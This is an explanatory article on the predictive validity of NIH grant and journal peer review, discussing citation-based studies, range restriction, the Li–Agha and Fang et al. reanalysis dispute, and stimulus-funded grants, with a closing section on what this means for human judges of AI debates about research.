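# How well expert peer review predicts research impact, and what that means for human judges of AI debates about research

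## How expert review works and how its predictions are tested

Peer review is the evaluation of research by other researchers who are competent in its field. Funders use it to choose which proposals to pay for, and journals and conferences use it to choose which papers to publish. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research, distributed more than 80% of its $39 billion budget through peer review, according to *Peer review for science funding*, a literature survey by Tartari and Kolympiris.

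A grant reviewer reads a research plan and judges how good it is. That judgment is a forecast, and researchers have tried to test it by comparing reviewers' scores with what the work later produced, usually measured by citations to its papers. This method has several problems, and much of the difficulty comes from the way review itself works.

### From application to award at the NIH

Much of the evidence concerns NIH grants. The NIH assigns each application to a panel of scientists called a study section. At least three members, the assigned reviewers, read the application closely and write critiques. Each also scores it on particular criteria, such as the significance of the problem, and gives it a preliminary "overall impact" score from 1 (exceptional) to 9. The NIH describes these steps in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

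The overall impact score is explicitly a prediction, since NIH guidance tells reviewers to judge a project's potential to exert a "sustained, powerful influence on the field". Reviewers decide how to weigh the separately scored criteria for each application instead of using a formula, so a project with many small weaknesses in its methods can still get an excellent overall score if the rest is strong enough.

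The preliminary scores then determine which applications the panel discusses, usually roughly the better half. Applicants in the other half receive the written critiques but no final score. At the meeting, the panel takes applications in order of their preliminary scores, and the primary reviewer presents each one. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, an older guide to the process archived in 2017, a discussion generally lasts 10 to 15 minutes, and members who are not assigned to the application ask questions and skim it during the discussion. Before the meeting, an official who runs the review looks for any reviewer whose scores are far from the others', and the chair makes sure that the panel discusses the difference.

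After the discussion, every voting member enters a score, including those who have only skimmed the application. The NIH averages the scores, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. For example, an average of 1.34 becomes 1.3 and then 13, according to *Grant stage indicator*, a guide from the NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute (NIAID). Many applications, including those for the R01, the agency's standard project grant, also receive a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from the NIH's neurological disorders institute (NINDS), describes the percentile as the application's rank against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. A percentile of 12 means that about 12 in every 100 of those applications did better. Because the ranking is within one panel, it evens out differences between harsh and lenient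 panels.

In the second stage, each NIH institute's advisory council of scientists and public representatives considers the scores alongside the institute's priorities, as the University of Arizona explains to its applicants. The institute's director then makes the final decision. Until recently, about half of the institutes set a payline, the worst percentile they would normally fund. They funded most applications within the payline and made occasional exceptions outside it, so awards went largely in rank order.

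NIH (2025) announced that from the January 2026 council round its institutes would no longer rely on paylines and would consider scores together with priorities, budgets and the written critiques. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, a limit first introduced to clear the backlog from the 2025 lapse in federal funding. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded. NIH has also proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, partly because of the scores' "imperfect discriminative ability". Panels would still produce them, but applicants, staff and councils would see only one of three labels: "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post by an anonymous blogger who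 has sat on NIH panels, still described the plan as a proposal in early November 2026. The best-known tests of NIH scores concern grants from the older system, in which funding depended mostly on the ranking.

### Journals and conferences

Journal review involves fewer people and usually no meeting. Benda and Engels (2011), in *The predictive validity of peer review*, divide it into four decisions. An editor decides whether to send a manuscript out for review, then chooses the referees. The referees assess the work separately, and the editor weighs their advice and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Researchers commonly send a rejected paper to another journal. In computer science, especially machine learning, the main conferences publish full papers and review them much as journals do, but on a fixed schedule. Thousands of papers arrive by one deadline, several reviewers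 score each, the authors reply in writing, and senior reviewers and programme chairs make the decisions within a few months.

Researchers disagree about whether journal referees make forecasts. Tartari and Kolympiris say that only grant review involves forecasting, because journal referees judge completed work, and they therefore doubt that findings about journals carry over to grants. Benda and Engels point out that editors, especially at leading journals, want papers that will influence the field and ask referees to say why a paper might do so. Both observations seem right. A journal referee can inspect the data and has to guess only how other scientists will respond to them, while a grant reviewer must also guess whether the experiment will work.

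### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers who study expert review measure two properties. *Reliability* is how closely independent reviewers of the same work agree. *Predictive validity* is how closely reviewers' judgments match outcomes measured later.

Reviewers can agree with each other without predicting impact accurately. Suppose three reviewers score four proposals, with low scores being better, and all three give proposal A a 2, B a 3, C a 5 and D a 7. Ten years later, the papers from A have 20 citations, those from B 60, those from C 150 and those from D 400. The reviewers agreed perfectly but ranked the proposals in exactly the wrong order. Honest reviewers could make this mistake if, for example, D relied on a method that everyone trained in the field had learned to regard as hopeless. A fourth and fifth reviewer would then have made the same mistake.

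Disagreement among reviewers is harder to interpret. If a score depends mostly on who read the proposal, it can't predict much, so poor reliability limits validity. But Benda and Engels argue that agreement matters less than people suppose. Referees with different backgrounds often comment on different aspects of a paper, and an editor who reads the reports, instead of counting them as votes, may learn more from two referees who disagree than from two who agree. This argument applies less well where an average of the scores determines the rank, as at the NIH.

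Tartari and Kolympiris describe agreement among reviewers as a substitute that researchers use because validity is so difficult to measure directly. A study of agreement can show that reviewers are too inconsistent to predict well, but it can't show that consistent reviewers are right.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Testing a panel properly requires knowing what became of every proposal it scored, but researchers usually know this only for the funded ones. Most rejected proposals leave no record of what they would have produced, so, as Tartari and Kolympiris note, it is extremely difficult to establish whether a panel chose the best proposals. They mention Nobel laureates who complained of trouble getting their prizewinning work past grant committees, and the mRNA research behind Covid-19 vaccines, which failed to find funding for decades. Such cases show that panels make serious mistakes,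 but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody keeps a matching list of the rejected proposals that would have come to nothing.

Looking only at funded work can also understate how well a panel predicts impact. Suppose that a panel ranks ten proposals from best to worst and that a funder pays for all ten. Their papers later collect, in the panel's order, 80, 100, 70, 90, 40, 60, 20, 50, 30 and 10 citations. The correlation between a better rank and more citations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, is 0.85. Now suppose that the funder could afford only the first four. The correlation among those four is exactly zero. The panel's skill is the same in both cases, but the second leaves out the weak proposals that the panel correctly ranked at the bottom.

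Statisticians call this *range restriction*, the weakening of a measured correlation when an observer can see only a narrow band of cases. They can correct for it if they know the spread of scores among all applicants and assume that the relation inside the band continues outside it. The correction would fail for the four grants above because it scales up the observed correlation, which is zero for these grants. A weak correlation among funded grants may therefore mean either that reviewers can't predict impact, or that they can tell good proposals from bad ones but not very good ones from slightly better ones.

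The range of scores that the NIH funds has been narrowing. DrugMonkey reports that the overall success rate fell from about 20% in recent years to about 13% in fiscal year 2025, and that the percentile up to which the agency funded nearly every application fell from roughly 9 to 4. A future test of how well scores predicted the impact of those awards will therefore cover a narrower range, unless the end of paylines leads institutes to fund more applications with worse scores.

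### Money as a cause of success

Researchers can fill in the missing cases by tracking down rejected applicants and comparing their later work with that of the winners, but this comparison mixes the reviewers' skill with the effect of their decision, because a grant pays for staff, equipment and time. If a winner publishes ten papers and a rejected applicant publishes four, the panel may have picked the better scientist, or the grant may have made the extra six papers possible.

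In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy explains that the advantage of studying only grants the NIH funded is that the results can't simply reflect the difference between having a grant and not having one. But leaving out unfunded proposals causes range restriction. Studies that avoid one of these problems tend to have the other, and a study's design usually shows which one the researchers thought was worse.

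Funding may have less effect in some settings than one would expect. Tartari and Kolympiris cite several studies that compared researchers who narrowly won funding with others who narrowly missed it. These studies found no significant difference in later careers as long as the losers found money elsewhere. But they only covered applicants near the cut-off, where a panel's preference is weakest. Journals offer a cleaner test because many rejected manuscripts are published elsewhere, and anyone can count their citations. Benda and Engels cite an earlier review's figure that more than half of the manuscripts a journal rejects on first submission later appear in another outlet. Even then, the journal's decision may affect citations, because a paper in a famous journal finds more readers.

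Correlation is one way to express predictive validity. Another is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a grant produces a *hit paper*, one among the most cited of its year (the top 1%, for example). The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose five grants have percentile scores of 2, 5, 9, 11 and 14, where lower is better, and the grants at 2 and 9 lead to hit papers. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The grant at 2 outranks all three failures and the grant at 9 outranks two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

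A ranking can have a high AUC even if most of the grants it places near the top never produce a hit paper. If only one grant in a hundred produces a hit paper, nine in ten of the grants in the top tenth of even a perfect ranking will not produce one.

### What citations measure

Most studies measure impact by counting citations, which are public, plentiful and cheap to collect. Benda and Engels describe two competing views of what the counts mean. One, which builds on the sociologist Robert K. Merton's account of science, holds that a citation records an intellectual debt, so a heavily cited paper has influenced many others. The other holds that authors also cite to persuade, and that no clear norms govern the practice. In support of the first view, citations correlate with other signs of standing, such as prizes, research funding and the opinions of peers. In support of the second, they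 also depend on the field, the journal, the author, the readership and the date of publication.

Some of these influences are easy to allow for. A 2005 paper has had longer to collect citations than a 2020 paper, and fields differ in how many references their papers list, so careful studies compare papers of the same age in the same field. Fame is harder to allow for. Well-known scientists attract citations partly because they are well known, and reviewers may favour them for the same reason, so a panel that only rewarded reputation could look like a good forecaster.

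Citations are also heavily skewed. If nine grants yield 20 citations each and a tenth yields 820, the average is 100, which is typical of none of them, and the panel's apparent skill depends on where it ranked the tenth. Researchers deal with this by compressing the scale, such as by taking logarithms, or by asking only whether a grant led to a hit paper. Neither method makes a single count reliable. Benda and Engels conclude that citation counts are unreliable for individual papers but can be valid for large bodies of work, such as everything a journal publishes or an agency funds. Citation studies can therefore help test whether panels predict impact overall, but they provide very little evidence about whether a particular reviewer was right about a particular proposal.

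Citations also miss some kinds of influence, such as when doctors adopt a treatment. In June 2026 the NIH asked the public how it should measure scientific impact, in its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026). *NIH Seeks Input on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact*, a notice for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the aim as finding measures beyond publication and citation counts. For testing reviewers, citations are still closer than health outcomes to what the reviewers try to predict, because the NIH asks its panels to judge influence within a research field and leaves relevance to public health to its own staff. But the people who cite and the people who review belong to the same community. If the whole field undervalues an idea, the scores and the citations will both be low, and the reviewers will seem to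 have been right.

### AI debates about research

People who judge AI debates about research face a similar difficulty. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer is better. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, since someone who would never have found the flaw in an argument alone may recognise it once a rival system points it out. Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, where they can check whether the judge chose correctly. A debate over which line of research to pursue has no known answer. The judge hears arguments about work that nobody has done, much like panel members who skim an application while their colleagues argue over it. Any evidence that the judge chose well will come years later, if it comes, and probably only for the line of research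 that went ahead.

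## NIH grant scores and the citations that followed

Until 2015, most of the evidence on whether NIH scores predict citations came from small studies of single institutes. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, cite two of them. Jeremy Berg, a former director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), found no relation between the percentile scores of more than 400 renewals, grants that continue an existing project, and the number of papers they produced. Danthi and colleagues (2014) examined 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found that scores predicted neither papers nor citations, even after adjusting for many other variables.

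Berg's earlier figures are less negative. While still director of NIGMS, he wrote two posts for the institute's blog, the second titled *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011). The posts cover 789 R01 grants from fiscal year 2006, 432 of them renewals. By April 2011 the median grant had led to 73 citations, and the middle half ranged from 26 to 156.

Berg ranked the grants from best score to worst and added up their citations in that order. The best-scored half had somewhat more than the roughly 50% of citations expected if scores and citations were unrelated. Berg expressed the excess as a Gini coefficient, which would be near 0 for a random order. It was 0.096, or 3.5 standard deviations above what he got by simulating random orders, so chance is a poor explanation. The relation between scores and citations was steeper for renewals than for new grants. Highly cited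 papers, however, were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores.

Fang and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Berg as finding no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with Berg's 2011 results, in which scores were most predictive for renewals. Sample size may partly explain the difference. If the true correlation were 0.09, roughly the value in the larger studies below, a study of 400 grants would miss it about half the time. A study of 1,492 grants would usually detect it, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the result from the heart institute.

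To help explain the conflicting findings, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) analyzed a larger sample of the heart institute's grants, 6,873 new cardiovascular awards. This time it found a modest association between better percentile scores and papers among the 10% most cited for their topic, type and year.

### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha ran the largest test, which they published as *Big names or big ideas* in *Science* in April 2015. They found the papers that acknowledged each of 137,215 R01 grants, funded by the NIH between 1980 and 2008, within five years of the grant's approval. They counted citations to those papers up to 2013, as well as patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. The median grant had 116 citations and the average grant had 291, because a few grants had thousands. The average percentile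 score was 14.2, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10.17 points.

Scores from a panel that only rewarded reputation might still correlate with citations, so Li and Agha wanted to know what reviewers add to the information in a CV. They called this "value-added", a term from research on schools, where it means a teacher's contribution to pupils' results after allowing for the pupils' earlier results.

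They used Poisson regression, a method for outcomes that are counts. It fits an equation of this form:

expected citations = exp(β × percentile score + controls)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The controls are everything else the researchers want to hold constant, and β is the number they estimate. Because the score is in the exponent, each additional point multiplies expected citations by the same factor instead of subtracting a fixed number.

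With all controls included, Li and Agha estimated β at −0.0158. A score one point worse multiplies expected citations by exp(−0.0158), or 0.984, a drop of about 1.6%. A score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse multiplies them by exp(−0.0158 × 10.17), or 0.852, a drop of 14.8%.

They ran the regression six times, each time keeping the earlier controls and adding more. Each row of the table gives one regression's coefficient for citations and the drop in citations and papers associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

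| Controls added | Coefficient (citations) | Fewer citations | Fewer papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0203 | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Panel and year, NIH institute | −0.0215 | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Applicant's publication record | −0.0162 | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Degrees, years since doctorate | −0.0164 | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| Earlier NIH grants | −0.0162 | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Institution, gender, ethnicity | −0.0158 | 14.8% | 7.3% |

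In the second row, Li and Agha compare each grant only with others that the same panel reviewed in the same year, which removes most differences between fields and between old and new grants. Scores were still related to citations. Controlling for the applicant's publication record then reduced the relation by about a quarter, and the controls they added after that changed it little.

They read this stability as evidence that reviewers were not just rewarding prestige. If reviewers had been, each added control for prestige should have weakened the relation further. The researchers also looked at applicants who had never held an NIH grant, for whom a reputation with reviewers should matter less. A one-point better score was associated with 1.43% more citations for these applicants and 1.46% more for those with earlier grants.

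This is good evidence, though some of the reviewers' apparent skill could come from knowing which topics are fashionable, since those topics attract citations. Comparing grants within a panel and year doesn't remove this effect, because topics within one panel also differ in popularity.

The relation was stronger for outstanding papers than for citations in general. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the top 0.1% of their year, 19.1% fewer in the top 1%, 16.0% fewer in the top 5%, and about 14% fewer patents. Li and Agha's result is evidence, at least among funded projects, against the argument of many NIH critics that, as money grew tighter, panels were turning away from risky projects with the potential for great influence.

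Reviewers' skill was concentrated at the top of the ranking. Li and Agha estimated the curve separately around each score, so the best-scored grants did not have to follow the same pattern as the rest. A grant near percentile 0, the best score, could expect 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than a similar one near the 10th percentile. That gap is as large as the average number of such papers per grant in the sample. Between percentiles 20 and 30 the difference was 0.0004. A grant at the 10th percentile is close to the average for funded grants, so the best-scored grants could expect about twice the average number of hits. Clancy takes this as a sign that reviewers are not especially good forecasters, because he would have expected an accurate panel's favourites to have something like ten times the chance of a hit.

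Better-scored grants produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation distribution, and scores had no visible relation to the number of papers in the bottom fifth. This may be partly because better-scored grants produce more papers overall. Grants that the NIH funded despite scores worse than 50, about 1% of the sample, did better than expected from their scores, probably because staff had chosen them individually.

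Li and Agha studied only applications that had already passed a review panel, so they could not test whether reviewers are needed to weed out the bad ones. Their finding about little-cited work therefore does not necessarily support the Nintil blog's inference that a funder could use publication records to remove weak applicants and save reviewers for choosing among the rest.

### The reanalysis

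The microbiologists Fang, Bowen and Casadevall obtained the same data and kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better. They thought this range mattered most to applicants because paylines seldom went beyond 20 and had been around 10 at some institutes.

They also found that each additional percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer papers. But a straight line through the scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes (r² = 0.0078), and a more flexible model that did not assume a straight line accounted for about 1%. The scores were barely better than guessing at separating grants above the median for citations from those below it (AUC = 0.54, where 0.5 is chance).

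One figure in the paper doesn't fit the others. Fang and colleagues write that if a funder could pay for only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being chosen. A grant in the bottom half would then have a 42% chance. If we pick one grant from each half, the chance that only the more-cited one is funded is 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.336. The chance that both or neither are funded is 0.487, and guessing would rank half of those pairs correctly, which adds 0.244. The total is an AUC of 0.58, but the AUC they measured was 0.54. The average scores of the two halves, 9.2 and 9.9, imply that a grant in the top half would have about a 53% chance of being chosen, which is the better figure to use.

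Fang and colleagues also report that 17% of the grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, produced no citations (334 of 1,987). Some of these grants may have led to cited papers that the data miss, because they link a paper to a grant only if the paper acknowledges it, and Li and Agha note that some researchers fail to do so. The 17% shows that an excellent score doesn't guarantee citations, but not how much such a score helps, because Fang and colleagues give no matching figure for grants with worse scores.

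They concluded that reviewers can tell very strong applications from the rest but can't rank the good ones. They suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% and that the NIH then choose among those at random or according to its priorities.

### One dataset, two headlines

*The Scientist* covered Li and Agha's paper in 2015 and the reanalysis in 2016, under the headlines "Study: peer review predicts success" and "NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success". The two teams used the same grants and disagreed much less about the numbers than the headlines suggest.

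Fang and colleagues attributed the difference to the range of scores. Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, which would have no chance of funding today, and these could have produced a relation that doesn't exist among strong applications. Nintil's writer found this implausible because Li and Agha's curves are steepest among the best scores, where grants with much worse scores have no influence. Li and Agha's appendix supports this objection. When they kept only grants with scores of 15 or better, a score one point better was associated with 2.9% more citations, compared with 1.6% in the full sample.

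Fang and colleagues' scores are spread about half as widely as those in Li and Agha's full sample, which lowers the correlation, but their slope is almost twice as steep, so the two correlations are nearly equal. In the full sample, without controls, Li and Agha found a straight-line slope of 5.3 citations per point. The correlation is that slope times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the standard deviation of the citations, or 5.3 × 10.17 / 574 = 0.094, which gives an r² of 0.009. Fang and colleagues' r² of 0.0078 corresponds to a correlation of 0.088. In both studies, scores explain less than 1% of the variation in citations.

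Clancy's best guess is that the disagreement comes from the scale of measurement. Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes dominate, while Li and Agha's main model works in proportions, which he thinks suit skewed data better. Scale certainly affects r². Nintil's writer describes a study of another American funder, by Gallo and colleagues (2014), in which the most-cited grant had a poor score and the researchers dropped it as an outlier. One such grant can change a correlation substantially. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because straight-line regressions on raw counts also showed a clear relation in both Li and Agha's study and Fang and colleagues'.

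The two studies differ mostly in the question they asked, so both can be right. Li and Agha asked how much citations change on average as scores get worse, while Fang and colleagues asked how much of the difference between individual grants the scores explain. Suppose a funder can pay for one in ten applications. It could take the ten best percentiles, with an average score of about 5, or draw lots among the top 20, with an average of about 10. On Fang and colleagues' slope of 9.6 citations per percentile point, the lottery would produce 48 fewer citations per grant, about a sixth of the average. On Li and Agha's estimate for scores of 15 or better, which compares grants within a panel and year, the loss would be about 13%. Over thousands of grants, that is a lot of citations. But an applicant who lost to a rival five points ahead would have good reason to think the order was close to arbitrary,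 because grants with identical scores differ by hundreds of citations.

Fang and colleagues' claim that scores carry no information between the 3rd and 20th percentiles is weaker than their general point. They compared the average citations at each percentile with those at every worse percentile, and only grants at the 2nd percentile or better were distinguishable from all of them. With roughly 5,000 grants at each percentile and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 citations between neighbouring percentiles. Their slope implies a real gap of 9.6, so their test would miss a steady decline at almost every percentile.

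They also worried that the small correlation they found was partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so newer grants would have both better scores and more citations. This could affect their figures because they couldn't adjust for the year of the award. Li and Agha avoided the problem by comparing grants within the same year.

Li and Agha replied in the comments on the reanalysis. Clancy agrees with them on method but thinks both papers show that scores are not very informative, which seems the fair reading of the size of the effect. Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the best-scored applications, and the NIH's proposal to show staff only a label such as "most competitive" would hide differences among those applications.

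### Correcting for the applications nobody funded

All these correlations come from funded grants, so range restriction must have weakened them. The usual correction assumes that the line relating citations to scores would have the same slope, and the same scatter around it, among the applications that the NIH rejected.

The scores in Fang and colleagues' sample have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. At 9.6 citations a point, differences in score account for a spread of 54 citations. Since the correlation is 0.088, the total spread must be about 54 / 0.088, or 610 citations, nearly all of it (about 607) unrelated to score. Across all applications, percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 28.9. With the same slope, score would account for a spread of 9.6 × 28.9, or 277 citations. If the spread unrelated to score stayed at 607, the total would be √(277²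 + 607²), or about 667. The corrected correlation is 277 / 667, or roughly 0.4.

The correlation of 0.4, which would make NIH panels respectable forecasters, depends on a straight-line relation between scores and citations that can't hold for all applications. The average grant in Li and Agha's data has a percentile score of 14 and 291 citations. If citations fell by 9.6 for each point the score worsened, they would reach zero at about percentile 44, and more than half of all applications would have a negative number of citations. The relation must flatten out somewhere, and Li and Agha's curves suggest that it begins to do so around percentile 20.

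If citations instead fell by a constant 2% with each percentile point, as in Li and Agha's simplest model, applications at percentile 0 would average about 380 citations and those at percentile 100 about 50. With the same scatter as before, the correlation over the full range of percentiles would be only about 0.16.

The true value could also be higher than either figure. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can generally spot applications with serious flaws, and if many rejected projects would have failed outright, citations might drop sharply somewhere below the payline. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) cite a test for selecting trainee pilots, reported by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, where outcomes were known across the full range of scores. The test correlated at 0.64 with success in training among all applicants,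 but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. If the test scores followed a bell curve, the standard correction would raise 0.18 to about 0.4, well short of 0.64. So the correction can err in either direction, and nobody can tell which from funded grants alone.

### Whether these comparisons test peer review

Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's panels. Nakamura helped both of the other teams get their data, but he and Lindner argued that comparing scores with citations is not a valid test of peer review. They examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. Of the funded applications, 97% had scores of 30 or better, so they covered only a very narrow range of scores.

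The few funded applications with worse scores were also unrepresentative, because institute staff had chosen them for reasons that the scores did not capture. Funded projects often differed from the ones reviewers had scored, because institutes negotiate with applicants after the review, and applicants may drop weak experiments or fix a flawed design. Lindner and Nakamura could not observe these changes directly, so they inferred them from shorter project periods, longer delays before the award, and budget cuts, which were larger when scores were worse.

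These points mostly suggest that the studies underestimate reviewers. If staff fund the best of the poorly scored applications and then improve them, a real difference in quality will shrink before anyone can measure it. Lindner and Nakamura therefore have a strong argument against treating a weak correlation as proof that panels can't judge, but a weaker one against Li and Agha, who found a relation despite these obstacles. Budget cuts could instead make reviewers look more accurate than they are, by making poorly scored projects less productive, but Li and Agha's estimate did not change when they controlled for grant size.

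The objection to citations is harder to answer. Besides the familiar point that authors cite to persuade, Lindner and Nakamura argue that dramatic, statistically significant results attract more citations than equally relevant null results. Some of these dramatic results are exaggerated or wrong, including some with more than 1,000 citations. If reviewers like bold claims for the same reasons that other scientists cite them, scores could predict citations without predicting whether the work was right, and controlling for the applicant's career would not reveal this. The time limit on outcomes also matters, because some of the most important work looks unproductive for years. Flores (2026) made this point in *Marginalia · July 2026*, a personal blog, in response to the NIH's request for ideas on measuring impact. Li and Agha got almost the same estimate when they counted papers from the first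 ten years instead of five, but that only partly addresses this concern.

According to Lindner and Nakamura, a valid test of the scores would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores, leave them unchanged after the review, and judge them by something better than citation counts. As of 2015, nobody had run such a test at the NIH. In the existing data, funded applications with better scores received more citations on average, and the difference was largest among the very best scores. But the scores were a poor guide to which of two funded grants would do better.

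## Grants funded outside the panel's ranking

Funders sometimes pay for proposals that their panels ranked below the usual cut-off. Without the random test that Lindner and Nakamura asked for, these cases are the best available test of a ranking. Because all the projects are funded, having a grant can't by itself explain a difference in impact between the low-ranked and higher-ranked ones. Including the low-ranked projects also widens the range of scores, which is narrow enough to weaken most correlations.

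In the earlier example of ten ranked proposals, the four that the funder could afford showed no relation between rank and citations. Suppose the funder then finds money for the next three, which collect 40, 60 and 20 citations. The first four average 85 and these three average 40, so the panel's skill becomes clear.

The comparison is cleanest when the extra money arrives for reasons unrelated to the proposals and the funder doesn't pick which low-ranked proposals receive it. The largest case, the US economic stimulus of 2009, met the first condition but not the second, because NIH staff chose among the proposals that had narrowly missed funding.

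### The 2009 stimulus

In February 2009 Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25 to 30 billion. The agency put $1.7 billion of this into applications that had earned good scores but missed the payline in fiscal year 2008 or 2009. The applicants had written their proposals without knowing the money would be available.

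Park, Lee and Kim (*Project Selection in NIH*, 2014) compared 2,790 of these stimulus grants with 9,866 that the NIH funded from its regular budget in 2009 and 2010. All were new projects, and the researchers kept only regular grants that answered the same funding announcements as the stimulus grants. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it and the citations to its most-cited paper.

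The table shows how far the stimulus grants fell short of regular grants under the same announcement, among projects that published at least one paper. The figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage differences. The second column covers only projects that began between May and September 2009, because stimulus projects tended to start later in the year and so had less time to publish.

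| Outcome | All projects | Same starting months |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per project | 5% | 8% |
| Papers per dollar | 9% | 13% |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 10% | 14% |
| Those citations per dollar | 14% | 19% |

According to Clancy, the study found that normally funded proposals produced 13% more publications. In Park and colleagues' manuscript, 13% is the gap in papers per dollar among projects that started in the same months, and the gap in the number of papers is smaller.

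The two groups differed more in their best papers. Among projects that published anything, 7% of the regular grants and 4% of the stimulus grants produced a paper in the top 5% of the sample for citations, adjusted for the paper's age. Including projects that published nothing, the shares are roughly 5% and 2.5%. Regular grants were no less likely to fail completely once Park and colleagues compared projects under the same announcement. They take this as evidence against the complaint that the NIH prefers safe projects, since its first choices had more big successes and varied more in their citations.

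The gap in average output came mainly from R01 grants. Among the smaller grants for pilot and exploratory work, the two groups did about equally well on average. Park and colleagues could not tell whether this was because such proposals are harder to judge or because the NIH deliberately accepts less certain ones.

Some of the gap probably reflects the length of the projects rather than the panels' judgment. In the sample, 97% of stimulus projects but only 35% of regular ones ended within two years. At the heart institute, for example, staff approached investigators whose grants were within 10 percentile points of the payline and asked them to fit projects planned for four or five years into two. A shortened project will probably produce less, however good the idea was. But the institutes could also choose among near misses. If staff picked the most promising ones, the stimulus grants were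 better than typical applications with the same scores, which would have narrowed the gap.

When Park and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the projects and investigators, such as team size and earlier NIH funding, the gap almost disappeared. They suggest that the NIH may have little insight beyond these characteristics. But they measured team size by counting the authors on the papers each project later published. A project that publishes more papers will usually have more authors, so adjusting for team size removes part of the gap they were trying to explain. Li and Agha adjusted only for information that existed before the review, and most of the relation between scores and citations remained.

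### Whole groups and neighbours

Park and colleagues had no access to review scores, so they could not make the comparison they preferred, between grants that narrowly cleared the payline and grants that narrowly missed it. Instead, they compared all the grants above the line with a batch from below it. The regular group therefore included the grants the panels ranked highest, and Li and Agha found that scores predict best at the very top.

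Regular grants can average more citations than stimulus grants even if the order near the payline is arbitrary. Suppose that the payline is 15, that grants with percentiles from 0 to 5 average 400 citations, and that all grants from 5 to 25 average 300. The regular grants then average 333 citations and the stimulus grants, from 15 to 25, average 300, or 10% fewer, even though a grant at 14 and a grant at 16 have the same prospects.

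Comparisons of grants closer to the funding cut-off have found little or no difference. In an August webinar (NIH, 2026), Nora Volkow, director of NIH's drug abuse institute, said that the institute had used stimulus money to fund applications very close to the cut-off and later found no differences between them and grants funded in the usual way. She concluded that scores don't predict success, but her comparison doesn't support so broad a claim, because even a fairly good panel would have the most trouble separating applications near the cut-off. Gowder reports a similar study of NIH awards to small businesses, in which 479 normal awards did about as well as 19 stimulus awards or slightly better, but 19 awards are too few to reveal anything except a very large gap.

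*Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding with those who narrowly won it. The two groups published similar numbers of papers over ten years, but in the first five years 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, against 13.3% for the narrow winners. These figures cover only people who kept applying for or holding NIH grants. If weaker scientists were more likely to give up after a rejection, the remaining near misses would look better than the original group. The study therefore can't show whether the rejected projects were better than the funded ones, but it makes it hard to believe that panels were separating strong scientists from weak ones near the funding line.

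### Other funders and other outcomes

The American Institute of Biological Sciences reviews proposals for other organisations. Gallo and colleagues (2014) followed 227 projects that received funding after its reviewers had scored them from 1 (best) to 5. No funded project scored worse than 4. Clancy describes the relation between scores and citations as noisy but fairly consistent, with better-scored projects generally cited more. The projects with the very best scores were cited less than those just behind them, the opposite of Li and Agha's result, but he thinks the data are too noisy to make much of this.

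He also describes a Spanish study that didn't rely on citations. Clavería and colleagues (2000) asked new reviewers to read the proposals, reports and papers from 2,744 projects that Spain's Health Research Fund had supported, and to rate each finished project from 1 to 10. Projects that the original reviewers had called excellent or good scored 0.3 or 0.7 points higher, depending on which of two review commissions had judged them. The average score was 5.0, so the difference was small. The later reviewers may have shared the earlier ones' tastes, but they knew how the work had turned out.

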